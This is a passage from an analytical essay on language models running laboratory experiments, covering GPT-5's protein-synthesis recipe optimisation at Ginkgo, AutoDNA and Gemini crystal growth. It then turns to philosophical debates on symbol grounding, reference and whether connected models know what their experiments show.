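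For the first round, GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results, and relied entirely on what its weights contained. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* quotes OpenAI's Joy Jiao as saying that both companies were surprised to get "a non-zero amount of protein". The study went through six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
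|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better lysate, new DNA, internet access, a rival's paper and more data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A human-written scoring guide for choosing designs |

The best recipe made protein for $422 per gram. The previous record, from Olsen and colleagues in Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, was $698. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

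The number of recipes is less clear. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 recipes in their results, but more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in their discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger totals for the six rounds. The figures for the individual rounds add up to 480 plates but only 28,008 recipes. The larger totals might include follow-up or repeat plates, but neither document explains the difference. The discrepancy does not affect the cost per gram.

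### What people did between the rounds

GPT-5 wrote notes on each set of results. In its early notes, it pointed out that yields varied by more than 40 per cent between wells with the same recipe, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average. For example, four wells that yield 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15 grams per litre vary by about 41 per cent.

Such variation makes it hard to tell whether a recipe is good or did well by chance. With four wells per recipe, the standard error is about 20 per cent for each average and about 28 per cent for the difference between two similar recipes. The winning recipe's yield was 27 per cent above the previous record, so noise could easily have hidden or mimicked an improvement of that size.

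People found the causes by testing by hand which stock solutions formed solid particles and which ones the dispenser handled badly. They then diluted some solutions, replaced one ingredient with a similar one that stayed dissolved, and made the solution of the amino acid tyrosine more alkaline. Afterwards, the typical variation within a plate was 17 per cent. GPT-5 could detect the problem from the numbers, but they didn't show the particles in the bottles.

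People also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Before it had access to the paper by Olsen and colleagues, GPT-5 proposed more than 20, including some that turned out to be important in their recipe. This is evidence that it did more than copy their recipe, although the ideas may have come from older papers in its training data. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.

Before round 3, the researchers improved the lysate and changed the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, the paper by Olsen and colleagues, and more measurements, such as dispensing errors and actual incubation times. Yields rose and costs fell sharply. Because so much changed at once, these results don't show how much GPT-5's designs improved. Rerunning some round 2 recipes with the new lysate and DNA would have helped separate these effects.

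The comparison with the previous record has a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues took the record's yield and cost from the published paper and do not report testing that recipe at Ginkgo with their own lysate. Some of the difference could therefore come from the lysate or the laboratory.

### Where the saving came from

Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The previous record was $698 per gram, from a mixture that cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams. The new recipe cost $422 per gram and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, so its mixture cost about $1,283 per litre. If only the yield had improved, the cost would have fallen to $551 per gram. The rest of the saving came from the mixture costing $393 less per litre.

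Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier mixture. The other ingredients cost $60 per gram of protein in the earlier mixture and $26 in the new one, or about $144 and $79 per litre. That drop accounts for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre. The other $328 came from using less lysate, which fell from 30 to 25 per cent of the volume, and less DNA, whose concentration fell by 42 per cent.

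GPT-5 apparently did not choose these amounts. Smith and colleagues list 25 per cent lysate and the lower amount of DNA as standard for all reactions unless they note otherwise, and the machines added the same volume of each to every well. GPT-5 mainly contributed recipes that gave a high yield with less of the expensive ingredients. That is a useful result, but saying that GPT-5 cut the cost by 40 per cent gives it too much credit.

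Smith and colleagues do not report testing another optimiser, or random recipes, with the same number of plates. They mention earlier work that used machine learning to improve such mixtures, so suitable methods existed. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices and how much came from testing tens of thousands of mixtures. GPT-5's contribution can't be assumed, because models in the study of simulated organisms chose experiments only slightly better than chance.

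A second run might also have ended differently. Yanguas-Gil describes an agent that repeatedly tuned a simulated deposition process. The film growth it achieved was usually close to the best possible, but ten runs from the same starting point gave considerably different exposure times.

GPT-5's explanations are less well supported than its recipes. In round 5, for instance, mixtures with the ingredient spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine, and it may have added it mostly to recipes that were better in other ways. The cheapest recipe contained none. Smith and colleagues call the explanations plausible but in need of further experiments. Testing each recipe with and without spermidine would show the ingredient's effect directly.

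The recipes may not work as well for other proteins either. The researchers tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, and a standard laboratory test showed clear amounts of only six. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which also funded the work.

### AutoDNA and Gemini

At Ginkgo, people wrote the programs that ran the equipment, and GPT-5 filled in the recipes. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves more of this work to language models. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six agents that communicate in ordinary language. The agents plan experiments, search papers, suggest improvements, keep track of chemicals, write programs, and run them and check the results.

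The program-writing agent first turns each instrument's manual into a list of simple functions, each described in words. A machine that heats and cools samples, for example, has one function for setting the temperature and another for starting. With this list, the agent wrote working code for a test that detects particular DNA sequences, whereas without it the agent produced only an outline that no machine could run.

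The agent also had a robot arm close the tubes before heating, without being told to. Open tubes would have let the liquid evaporate. In the same program, it noticed that it had left out a transfer of liquid, which would have made the instruments heat and measure empty wells. After it added the transfer, the system classified eight samples the same way people did by hand. The model could avoid these mistakes without seeing the tubes, because people have written about evaporation and the program showed where each liquid was.

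Another experiment used feedback from the equipment. AutoDNA builds a strand of DNA by adding one base at a time. The agents raised the success rate per step from 93 to 98 per cent by changing the washing liquid, adding a detergent-like substance and using more of three other ingredients. At these rates, the share of strands that get all eight bases would rise from about 56 per cent (0.93⁸) to about 85 per cent. The agents then tried shorter reaction times but stopped when the yield fell. The final result was similar to what people had achieved by hand.

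AutoDNA also stored a 46-letter sentence in 78 strands of DNA, then read the strands and recovered the text. In the 2025 version, this took 25 instruments, 9,365 operations and almost 163 hours. Wataru Nakamura (中村, 2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, gives 11,382 operations for the version that appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. People still refilled supplies and maintained the machines. The *Nature* paper also reports identifying a cancer mutation, but according to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), clinical tests had already detected it. These are demanding tests of whether the cycle works, but people could check the results because they already knew the answers.

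Google has tested its own models on a harder problem, growing thin crystals from vapour in a furnace. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected the furnace to Co-Scientist, a research system based on Gemini models. Published recipes often fail in a different furnace because small differences in shape or gas flow affect the result.

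*惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that researchers described their furnace to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote control code for it within minutes. Three semiconductors grew as single layers on the first attempt, and at least five repeats confirmed the results. The researchers had never grown two of the three in that furnace before. The model adapted general knowledge to the furnace using only a description of it.

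The researchers also wanted a safer way to make a layered material from a family called MXenes. Co-Scientist produced 272 proposals, and people selected some of the highest-ranked ones for further work. After 25 rounds of experiments, they had a layered crystal that closely resembled the intended material in several tests, but they have not confirmed that it is that material. The model helped people reach a result that was not in a published recipe. Because people guided the search, this is weaker evidence of what the model could do by itself.

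The systems differ in what their models take in and what they write:

| System | Model and its inputs | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | GPT-4, trained on text and images | Four types of command |
| Anthropic's laser test | Claude, trained on text and images | Commands and a script |
| Ginkgo | GPT-5, takes text and images | Recipes in JSON |
| AutoDNA | Not named in the 2025 paper | Python programs |
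| Google's furnace | Gemini 3 Deep Think, takes text and images | Control code |

None of these is a clear test of a text-only model. The nearest is Ginkgo's work before round 3, when GPT-5 received the laboratory's results only as numbers in a text file. A text-only model could have read the same file, but whether it would have designed equally good recipes depends on how much GPT-5 had learned from images during training, which the study was not designed to measure.

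### Where the cycle breaks

Software checks catch only the mistakes someone thought to check for. At Ginkgo, two of GPT-5's 480 plates passed the checks but had serious errors. In one, GPT-5 tried to reduce a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells ended up too full. In the other, it divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. A mistake that slightly lowered yields would have been much harder to notice.

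Conditions that nobody measures can also mislead a model. The record yield of 3.04 grams per litre came from tubes that people prepared by hand. The same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre in the small wells of the automated plates. Smith and colleagues think this is mainly because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the wells. Of their six best recipes, the one that made the cheapest protein in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells. A model that relied only on the plates might have discarded that recipe, and GPT-5 could not have discovered the discrepancy from more plates of the same kind.

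When Google's researchers first tried to reproduce their layered crystal, only 11.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, according to 机器之心, mainly because a leak let too much oxygen into the furnace. After they cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the success rate rose to 68 per cent with the same material. At the lower rate, four attempts at a good recipe would all fail about 61 per cent of the time (0.885⁴), so a system that gave up after four failures would usually reject the recipe and attribute the failures to its chemistry. At 68 per cent, all four would fail only about 1 per cent of the time.

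An oxygen sensor might have revealed the leak, but only if someone had thought to install one. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists other problems of this kind, including contamination, mixed-up samples, gradual drift and failures that produce no error message. In AutoDNA, sequencing showed that most errors in the finished DNA were missing bases. Wu and colleagues suspect that the tiny magnetic beads holding the strands were clumping together, which the sequencing did not detect.

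A system can draw the wrong conclusion even from good readings. In 2023, an automated materials laboratory called the A-Lab reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, which led to a correction. Faster experiments do not help with this problem, and they give people more results to check.

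The Model Hardware Standard does not yet work with devices that have no programming interface, so a model cannot by itself use a balance that has only buttons and a display. A camera could read the display, but a person or robot would still have to press the buttons. Manufacturers can add interfaces, so this limit comes from existing equipment rather than from what a language model can learn.

The biotechnology company Genentech had a subtler problem when it used the standard to automate a common test for the amount of protein in a sample. The test requires a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to work together. Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs. According to Anthropic, the researchers had to guide it to recognise that the fault was physical.

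A chemist standing at the machine would probably have seen the bubbles. The model had only the errors, which a bug could also have caused. It could have tested the two explanations by running the same commands with plain water. If the errors disappeared, the sample was probably responsible, and if they continued, the code or the machine was more likely at fault. This test needs no new sensor, but the model would have to consider the sample as a possible cause before trying it.

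## Whether the model itself knows what its experiments show

Suppose a model connected to lab instruments measures how much light passes through a beaker clouded by undissolved powder. The reading is 41 per cent at 20 degrees and 78 per cent at 40 degrees. The model repeats both tests with fresh beakers, gets similar numbers, and writes "Warmth helps this powder dissolve". The sentence is true, and nobody had written it about this powder before. A chemist who reads it learns something about the powder, but it is less clear that the model has learned anything, because it may only have produced characters that mean something to the chemist.

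Whether the model knows what its experiments show depends partly on whether its words and internal states are about the powder at all. If they are, it is a further question whether being right about it for good reasons amounts to knowing.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean something without a person to interpret them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone with no first language who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would only be led from words to other words, never to the things they stand for.

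Harnad had in mind programs that handle symbols by explicit rules. Language models instead compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but a closed model has much the same difficulty. It learns from far more text than a dictionary contains and can pick up in great detail how words relate to each other, but all of its input is text.

A model connected to instruments isn't limited to defining words with other words. It can send a command and get back a number that depends on what is in the beaker. If the powder dissolves, for example, more light should pass through. When the model's expectations are wrong, the number will tend to differ from what it predicted, whereas a dictionary entry stays the same whatever the reader guesses. Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to the patterns that things produce on a system's senses, and one number from a light sensor is a very limited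 version of that.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which pulses tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one castaway. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. They take meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn this relation from the form of language alone.

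The story combines a prediction about performance with a claim about meaning. The prediction has not held up well for later models. GPT-5, for instance, designed protein recipes that worked before it received any laboratory results. But the claim about meaning could still be true, because good advice about sticks would not show that the octopus meant anything by "stick".

If a second cable connected the octopus to a winch and a force gauge on the island, the octopus could bend sticks until they broke and tell the castaway which kind was strongest. Its advice would then depend on the sticks themselves, not only on what people had said about sticks. Bender and Koller could still reply that the octopus receives only pulses and has learned only which pulses follow which.

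### Searle's room inside a robot

The philosopher John Searle made this kind of reply in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book, written in English, for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

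Some critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot that could see and move. Searle answered by imagining his room inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he passes out make motors move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. To him, they are only more symbols to match. He added that the critics had conceded his main point, since they now thought understanding required causal relations with the world as well as a program.

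An experiment can show that one quantity affects another without showing what either quantity is. In the powder experiment, the number 40 goes out of Searle's room and 78 comes in. If he were free to experiment instead of following the rules, he could learn that sending out larger numbers brings larger numbers back. But he is right that he couldn't tell whether he was heating a powder or opening a blind in front of a light meter, because both could produce the same numbers.

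A text-trained model has an advantage over Searle in his room because it can use what people have written about heaters and blinds. For example, to work out which device it controls, it could switch the device off and keep taking readings, since a beaker cools slowly while a blind stays where it is. Searle would still object that the new readings are only more symbols to the model.

A more basic reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and a part need not understand what the whole does. No nerve cell in a chemist's eye understands chemistry. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. But what a state is about may depend on what causes it and what it is for, not on what anyone inside the system can tell.

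### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, develop this last idea for language models. They leave understanding aside and ask only whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world without a person interpreting them. They find five relations that people call grounding, which the word "powder" can illustrate:

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
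|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing itself | "Powder" and the powder in the jar |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or from movement | "Powder" and how powder looks and feels |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Powder", "grain" and "fine" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | A user and a model settle which jar they mean |
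| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Powder" and a database entry |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other kinds of grounding connect them to more representations. Even a vivid mental image of powder is a representation, and something has to make it an image of powder. They make the same objection to Harnad's solution.

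They take two conditions for reference from theories that philosophers developed for animals and people. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because it carried that information. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, for example, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful.

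The history explains how a state can be wrong. In a well-known illusion, three notched discs make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. Edge-detecting cells that respond to the illusion misrepresent the scene, because their function is to respond to real edges. Smoke from a smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

Text-trained models meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text were in contact with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because the word reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to the substance itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more link in such a chain.

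The second condition is harder to meet because success at predicting the next token depends on another token, not on the world. They think human feedback can fill this gap. People rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and developers then train the model to produce answers people would rank highly. Internal states that help the model get facts right tend to survive this training, which gives them the function of carrying information about those facts.

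Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models without such training. Worked examples in a prompt might temporarily give a model such a function. A model trained only on lists of board game moves might develop states that track the board, because such states help it predict the next legal move.

### Why a robot body is not enough

On this account, a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things. It isn't necessary because a text-only model could meet both conditions. To show that it isn't sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Developers did not train the language model on whether the robot brought the apple, so the robot's successes and failures did not affect the model's weights. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures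 with captions, fails for a similar reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for this training to give it a standard of success that depends on the world.

A simulated agent in another experiment did better. It learned names such as "dax" for unfamiliar objects by looking at them, and got a reward for later picking up the right object when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's word refers to the object, at least within its virtual world.

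They also imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Such a model would connect words with sights, sounds and movements as richly as possible. But like a language model, it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

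In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that a language model "bolted onto a robotic body" does not gain any new ability to refer to things just because another part of the system moves. They contrast such a model with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what they perceive and do with whether they succeed.

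Running an experiment with a beaker does not change a model's weights, so the experiment gives the model at most the temporary kind of function that a prompt might provide. A retrained model is a clearer case, because training keeps the states that help to predict what happens in beakers. How developers trained a model may therefore matter more than whether it is connected to a laboratory.

This seems too strict if each new experiment needs its own training history. A chemist who reads a new instrument relies on abilities she acquired for other purposes, yet her conclusion is still about the powder. If earlier training on correct answers gave the model a general ability to use readings, that history could be enough.

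### Raters, sensors and what the training rewards

Other philosophers doubt that human feedback connects a model to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that a model's states at first represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then shifts them towards representing what people believe. If all the raters share a false belief, an answer that repeats it will score well. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model's training history gets its connection to the world from the raters. The theory became credible as an account of animals, whose states evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu thinks it is less convincing for systems selected for good language.

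Training on experimental results avoids much of this objection, because undissolved grains block light whatever the raters believe. But a thermometer that always reads too high creates a similar problem. A model that learns to reproduce the thermometer's error is correct by the standard of its training, so its internal state seems to be about the readout rather than the temperature.

Training the model on readings from several kinds of thermometer would help. Their errors would differ, so an internal state that tracked the temperature itself would be the most useful for predicting all the readings.

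Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, raised another difficulty. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers, such as those that keep a tank at a set temperature, so that their internal states lead to successful behaviour. If this is enough for a language model's states to be about something, it should be enough for a controller's states too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they say such states require neither a mind nor understanding, but then a model could pass their test without knowing anything.

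*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's words lack meaning because the same words can express different things, and models lack the intentions that settle which one a speaker means. "The solution is clear", for example, could describe a liquid or the answer to a problem. In a laboratory, the model's next step often removes the ambiguity. If it writes that the solution is clear and then stops the stirrer, it is treating the sentence as a description of the liquid. Whether the model intends anything by the sentence is still open, but the words have a definite role in what happens next.

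### Referential profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) argues that the idea of a word "hooking onto" a thing is too simple even for people. Rhee points out that nobody can look into another person's mind to see whether the word "Paris" is attached to Paris, so people judge by what a speaker can do, such as explain how Paris relates to other places, keep to the topic and accept corrections. A speaker who means the French capital should also be able to tell it from Paris, Texas.

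Rhee calls what lies behind these abilities a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that lets speakers converge on the same thing. Models lack human perception and memory, so they do not refer as humans do. But people refer to Napoleon and electrons without having perceived them, and Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference. People's dealings with the world shape language, language shapes the training data, and training turns the resulting patterns into stable relations among numbers in the model. Rhee does not think this gives the model understanding.

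Experiments could add to such a profile. Suppose a connected model describes a powder as undissolved and predicts that warming the beaker will let more light through. If it withdraws the description when the light doesn't increase, it is correcting itself based on how the powder behaves as well as on what speakers say. Models do not always do this. For example, the model that blamed gene G008 did so against its own evidence.

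A profile can also be more or less complete. A model might therefore refer quite securely to table salt, which people have written about in thousands of contexts, but much less securely to a new powder it has tested four times.

### A map that does not know the way home

Even if the model's sentence is about the powder, the model may not know that the sentence is true. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They compare this with the "worldly" knowledge of people, who have structured ideas of what exists and how it behaves. They think models could recover some worldly knowledge, and that the amount depends on what their tasks demand. A task that requires predicting what heaters do, for example, might favour an internal model of heat.

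In *LLMs don't know anything*, the philosophers Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson reject this and compare language models to maps and abacuses. A map does not know the way home, although it takes knowledge to make one and to use one. In their view a language model is likewise a tool, and only the people who make and use it know anything. They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which usually means knowledge of what one's own actions bring about, such as a rat has when it presses a lever to get food.

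Goddu and colleagues add that no amount of prediction can give a system the idea of making something happen. Someone watching coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, over and over, could predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them. The researchers think people get the idea of a cause from their own and others' actions, a view close to that of Menzies and Price.

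The traffic light argument has some force against a closed model, although text also contains reports of what people did and what happened next. It has much less force against a connected model, which could block the window and see whether the colours disappeared. GPT-5 did well on the blicket machine by choosing its own tests. Psychologists would take the same behaviour in an animal as good evidence that it had learned what its actions cause.

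The comparison with a map is harder to answer. Unlike a printed map, a connected model changes its next command after a surprising result. But a satellite navigation system also changes its route when a road closes, and few people would say that it knows the way. Goddu and colleagues' more basic objection is that language models are not agents and perform people's tasks instead of their own.

A laboratory technician also runs tests for someone else's purposes, and she knows the results, so working on another person's task can't be what rules out knowledge. Goddu and her colleagues could answer that the technician has needs and aims of her own, and that a model has none. If knowing requires needs and aims of one's own, better experiments alone will never give a model knowledge. Someone who thinks a reliable way of getting true answers is enough for knowledge will see no reason for this requirement.

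Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes a position between these, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, this kind of knowledge requires a single internal state that causes a whole pattern of answers. It is different from the unwritten know-how of the laser builders.

Researchers can test whether a model knows what its experiments show by changing its internal states. Suppose developers retrain a model on results for a powder, and researchers then find an internal state that seems to represent how warmth affects the powder. Changing that state should change the model's answers about warming, cooling and how much powder will settle out together. If each answer has a separate cause, the model has probably memorised them one by one.

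### Brains also receive only signals

A common defence of connected models starts from the fact that the brain receives only electrical impulses, and that those from the eye are of the same general kind as those from the ear. If chemists can know about powders through impulses, then receiving only tokens can't by itself prevent a model from knowing about them. This is a good answer to Searle's remark about more symbols, because a chemist's eyes and hands also give her brain only more impulses. Searle thought brains have causal powers that a program lacks, but he didn't describe these powers precisely enough for anyone to check whether a machine has them.

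The argument removes an objection but does not show that any particular system knows something, since even a light switch receives signals. A chemist also receives much richer signals than the connected model does. When she tilts a beaker, she sees the liquid move, feels the weight shift and hears grains slide along the glass, all within a second, while the model takes minutes to receive one number. More sensors and faster readings would reduce this difference.

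Another difference is that nerve impulses arrive without labels, so babies have to find out what goes with what, partly by moving and noticing the result. The model's number arrives labelled "light transmitted". This saves the model a lot of work, but it also makes the model rely on whoever wrote the label.

Suppose someone has swapped two cables, so that the number labelled "light transmitted" comes from a thermometer. The model could discover this by heating clear water, because the number would rise even though the water stayed clear. So the model can check some labels by intervening, provided that other labels are right and it suspects a mistake.

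Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that people depend on books, diagrams and instruments to learn about quarks and ancient cities, but they see a substantial difference in that a language model depends entirely on such sources. A sensor reduces this dependence but does not end it, because people built the sensor, chose what it would measure and supplied the words for its readings.

### Scientists who cannot check each other

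Another defence is that scientists do not check most of what they rely on. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point in 1985 with a physics paper that had 99 authors and reported how long certain very short-lived particles last. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and some would not have known how others arrived at a particular number. Hardwig thought this could mean either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by relying on others who do, or that only the group knows it.

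On the first description, relying on the technician who installed the light sensor doesn't by itself disqualify a model from knowing what its experiments show, since each physicist relied on 98 colleagues. But the physicists had reasons for their trust. They knew something about each other's training and earlier work, and each had first-hand knowledge of some part of the experiment.

A model's trust may be less well founded than an expert's. In SciPredict, models were much worse than experts at judging which of their predictions to trust. This matters more than whether the model has seen the experiment, because someone who trusts good and bad sources equally may be right, but only because the source happened to be good.

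Scientists who sign a paper are also answerable for it. Colleagues can question them, and dishonesty may end their careers. This accountability gives other people a reason to believe them, but it does not seem necessary for knowledge. A chemist who works alone and tells nobody her results can still know them.

Whether the model itself knows the result matters less under Hardwig's second description. GPT-5, the machines and the people at Ginkgo each contributed to the result. The group as a whole might know that one recipe makes the protein more cheaply, even if GPT-5 knows nothing. GPT-5 would then contribute to the group's knowledge as a thermometer contributes to a laboratory's.

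### A laboratory as part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that knowledge can be partly outside the head. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, so he looks up the address and finds that it is on 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it.

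Clark and Chalmers give conditions that the notebook meets. Otto has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can get the information easily, and he accepts it automatically. He also accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They were unsure whether this last condition is necessary.

A connected model's records can meet these conditions to different degrees. If the software adds a log of earlier experiments to the context window at the start of every session, the log is always available and easy to use. If the model has to search for the log and often doesn't, it is more like a book on a shelf. Models also tend to accept readings readily, even noisy ones. If the model wrote "warmth helps" after running the test, the note is there because the model accepted that finding at the time. A file of sensor readings that no model had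 processed would not be there for that reason.

The laboratory equipment itself does not meet the conditions, because there is no result to retrieve until the heater has run. A working laboratory gives the model a way to find out, just as a library he has never visited would give Otto a way to find out.

The example also depends on Otto having a mind. He wants to see the museum, and the notebook adds to beliefs and desires he already has. If a model has no beliefs, its log cannot extend them, so the conditions cannot show that a model knows anything. They can only help locate the knowledge if there is any. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask which part of a system with tools has states that are about the world. It could be the language model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or the cycle of acting and reading results.

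The choice affects whether deleting the log counts as forgetting. It does if the model and its log together knew the answer, but not if only the people in the laboratory knew it, because they would still know it.

Alternatively, the chemist could be in Otto's position, with the model's log as her notebook. She would then have to accept its entries without checking them. But models often named the wrong fault in the simulated organisms, so she would do better to check each entry, even if that means the log is not part of her mind.

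## What experiments cannot tell a human or a model

A model with the right instrument could measure every wavelength of light coming from a ripe tomato and perhaps still not know what red looks like. Philosophers call knowledge of what an experience is like phenomenal knowledge. Experiments also seem unable to show what matter is like apart from what it does, or whether the world is a computer simulation. Humans share these limits, though not always to the same extent.

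### Bats and lightning

Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) argues that doing this feels like something to a bat, but that humans can form only a sketchy idea of what it feels like. People can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but they learn only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

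Nagel contrasts this with lightning. A Martian scientist without vision could understand lightning as a physical event, because it has effects that other senses and instruments can detect. Scientists understand such events better as they rely less on how things look or sound to humans. But if they set aside the bat's point of view, they leave out what they wanted to know, so they could learn everything about a bat's brain and still not know what using sonar is like for the bat.

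A model connected to an electric field sensor is in much the same position as the Martian. It could learn a great deal about lightning. On Nagel's account, it could learn everything about the discharge itself and would miss only what people experience when they see it.

Nagel allows that we can partly understand experiences we can't have. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues, and someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He also proposes describing experiences in terms that make sense to beings who can't have them. The structure of an experience, such as the order of hues on the colour wheel, seems easiest to describe this way. But Nagel expects that anyone using this method to explain sight to a blind person would eventually "reach a blank wall".

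### Mary and the spectrometer

The philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Then she leaves and sees a red tomato. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, the argument is that Mary already knew all the physical truths but learns a new truth about what seeing red is like. Physical truths would therefore not be the whole truth, and physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, would be false.

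Jackson later changed his mind. Jackson, in *Postscript on Qualia*, says that the redness of red could in principle be deduced from enough knowledge of the physical nature of our world, even though it seems otherwise. Other philosophers accept that something changes for Mary but deny that she learns a new kind of fact:

- David Lewis thought she gains an ability. She can now recognise, remember and imagine red, much as someone who has only read about bicycles may later learn to ride one.
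- Earl Conee thought she becomes acquainted with the experience, as a person who knows every fact about a city becomes acquainted with it by going there.
- Others think she learns an old fact under a new description. Someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote a novel can later learn that Samuel Clemens wrote it, though these are the same fact.

Suppose a connected model has a spectrometer, an instrument that measures how much light arrives at each wavelength. People see a lamp emitting light at 530 nanometres as green and one at 650 as red. The model uses the spectrometer's readings to sort the lamps correctly and predict what people will call them. It can also distinguish lights that people can't. A suitable mixture of the green and red light looks much the same yellow as light of a single wavelength near 580 nanometres, but the spectrometer shows two peaks for the mixture and one for the pure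 light.

Mary could have sorted the lamps as well as the model does without leaving her room, using the same spectrometer with a black-and-white display. Sorting lamps therefore can't be the ability that Lewis says she gains when she leaves. He meant recognising red by how it looks and imagining it when it isn't there. If Conee is right, the model lacks acquaintance with red, and more readings will not provide it. If Mary learns an old fact under a new description, the model's experiments need not miss any fact. Only Jackson's original argument implies that they miss one, and that fact is about experience, not the light.

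A written test might not reveal what is missing. Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that if Mary could reason perfectly, it isn't clear she could answer any new questions after leaving the room, and at best she might answer the old ones faster.

Humans also cannot learn from experiments what it is like to be a bat, and a person blind from birth cannot learn from them what it is like to see colour. Whether a model is worse off than any human depends on whether it has experiences of its own, which nobody knows. If a model said "I see red", that would be poor evidence of experience, because its training text contains many sentences like that.

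Chalmers describes a puzzle that makes this harder to settle. A picture and a text that spells out the same image data both reach a model as numbers, and the model may process them in similar ways. Perhaps neither can give it sensory experiences, perhaps both can, or perhaps only pictures can, because they play a different role in the system. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans slightly towards treating the text as a kind of sensing too.

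### Newman's objection

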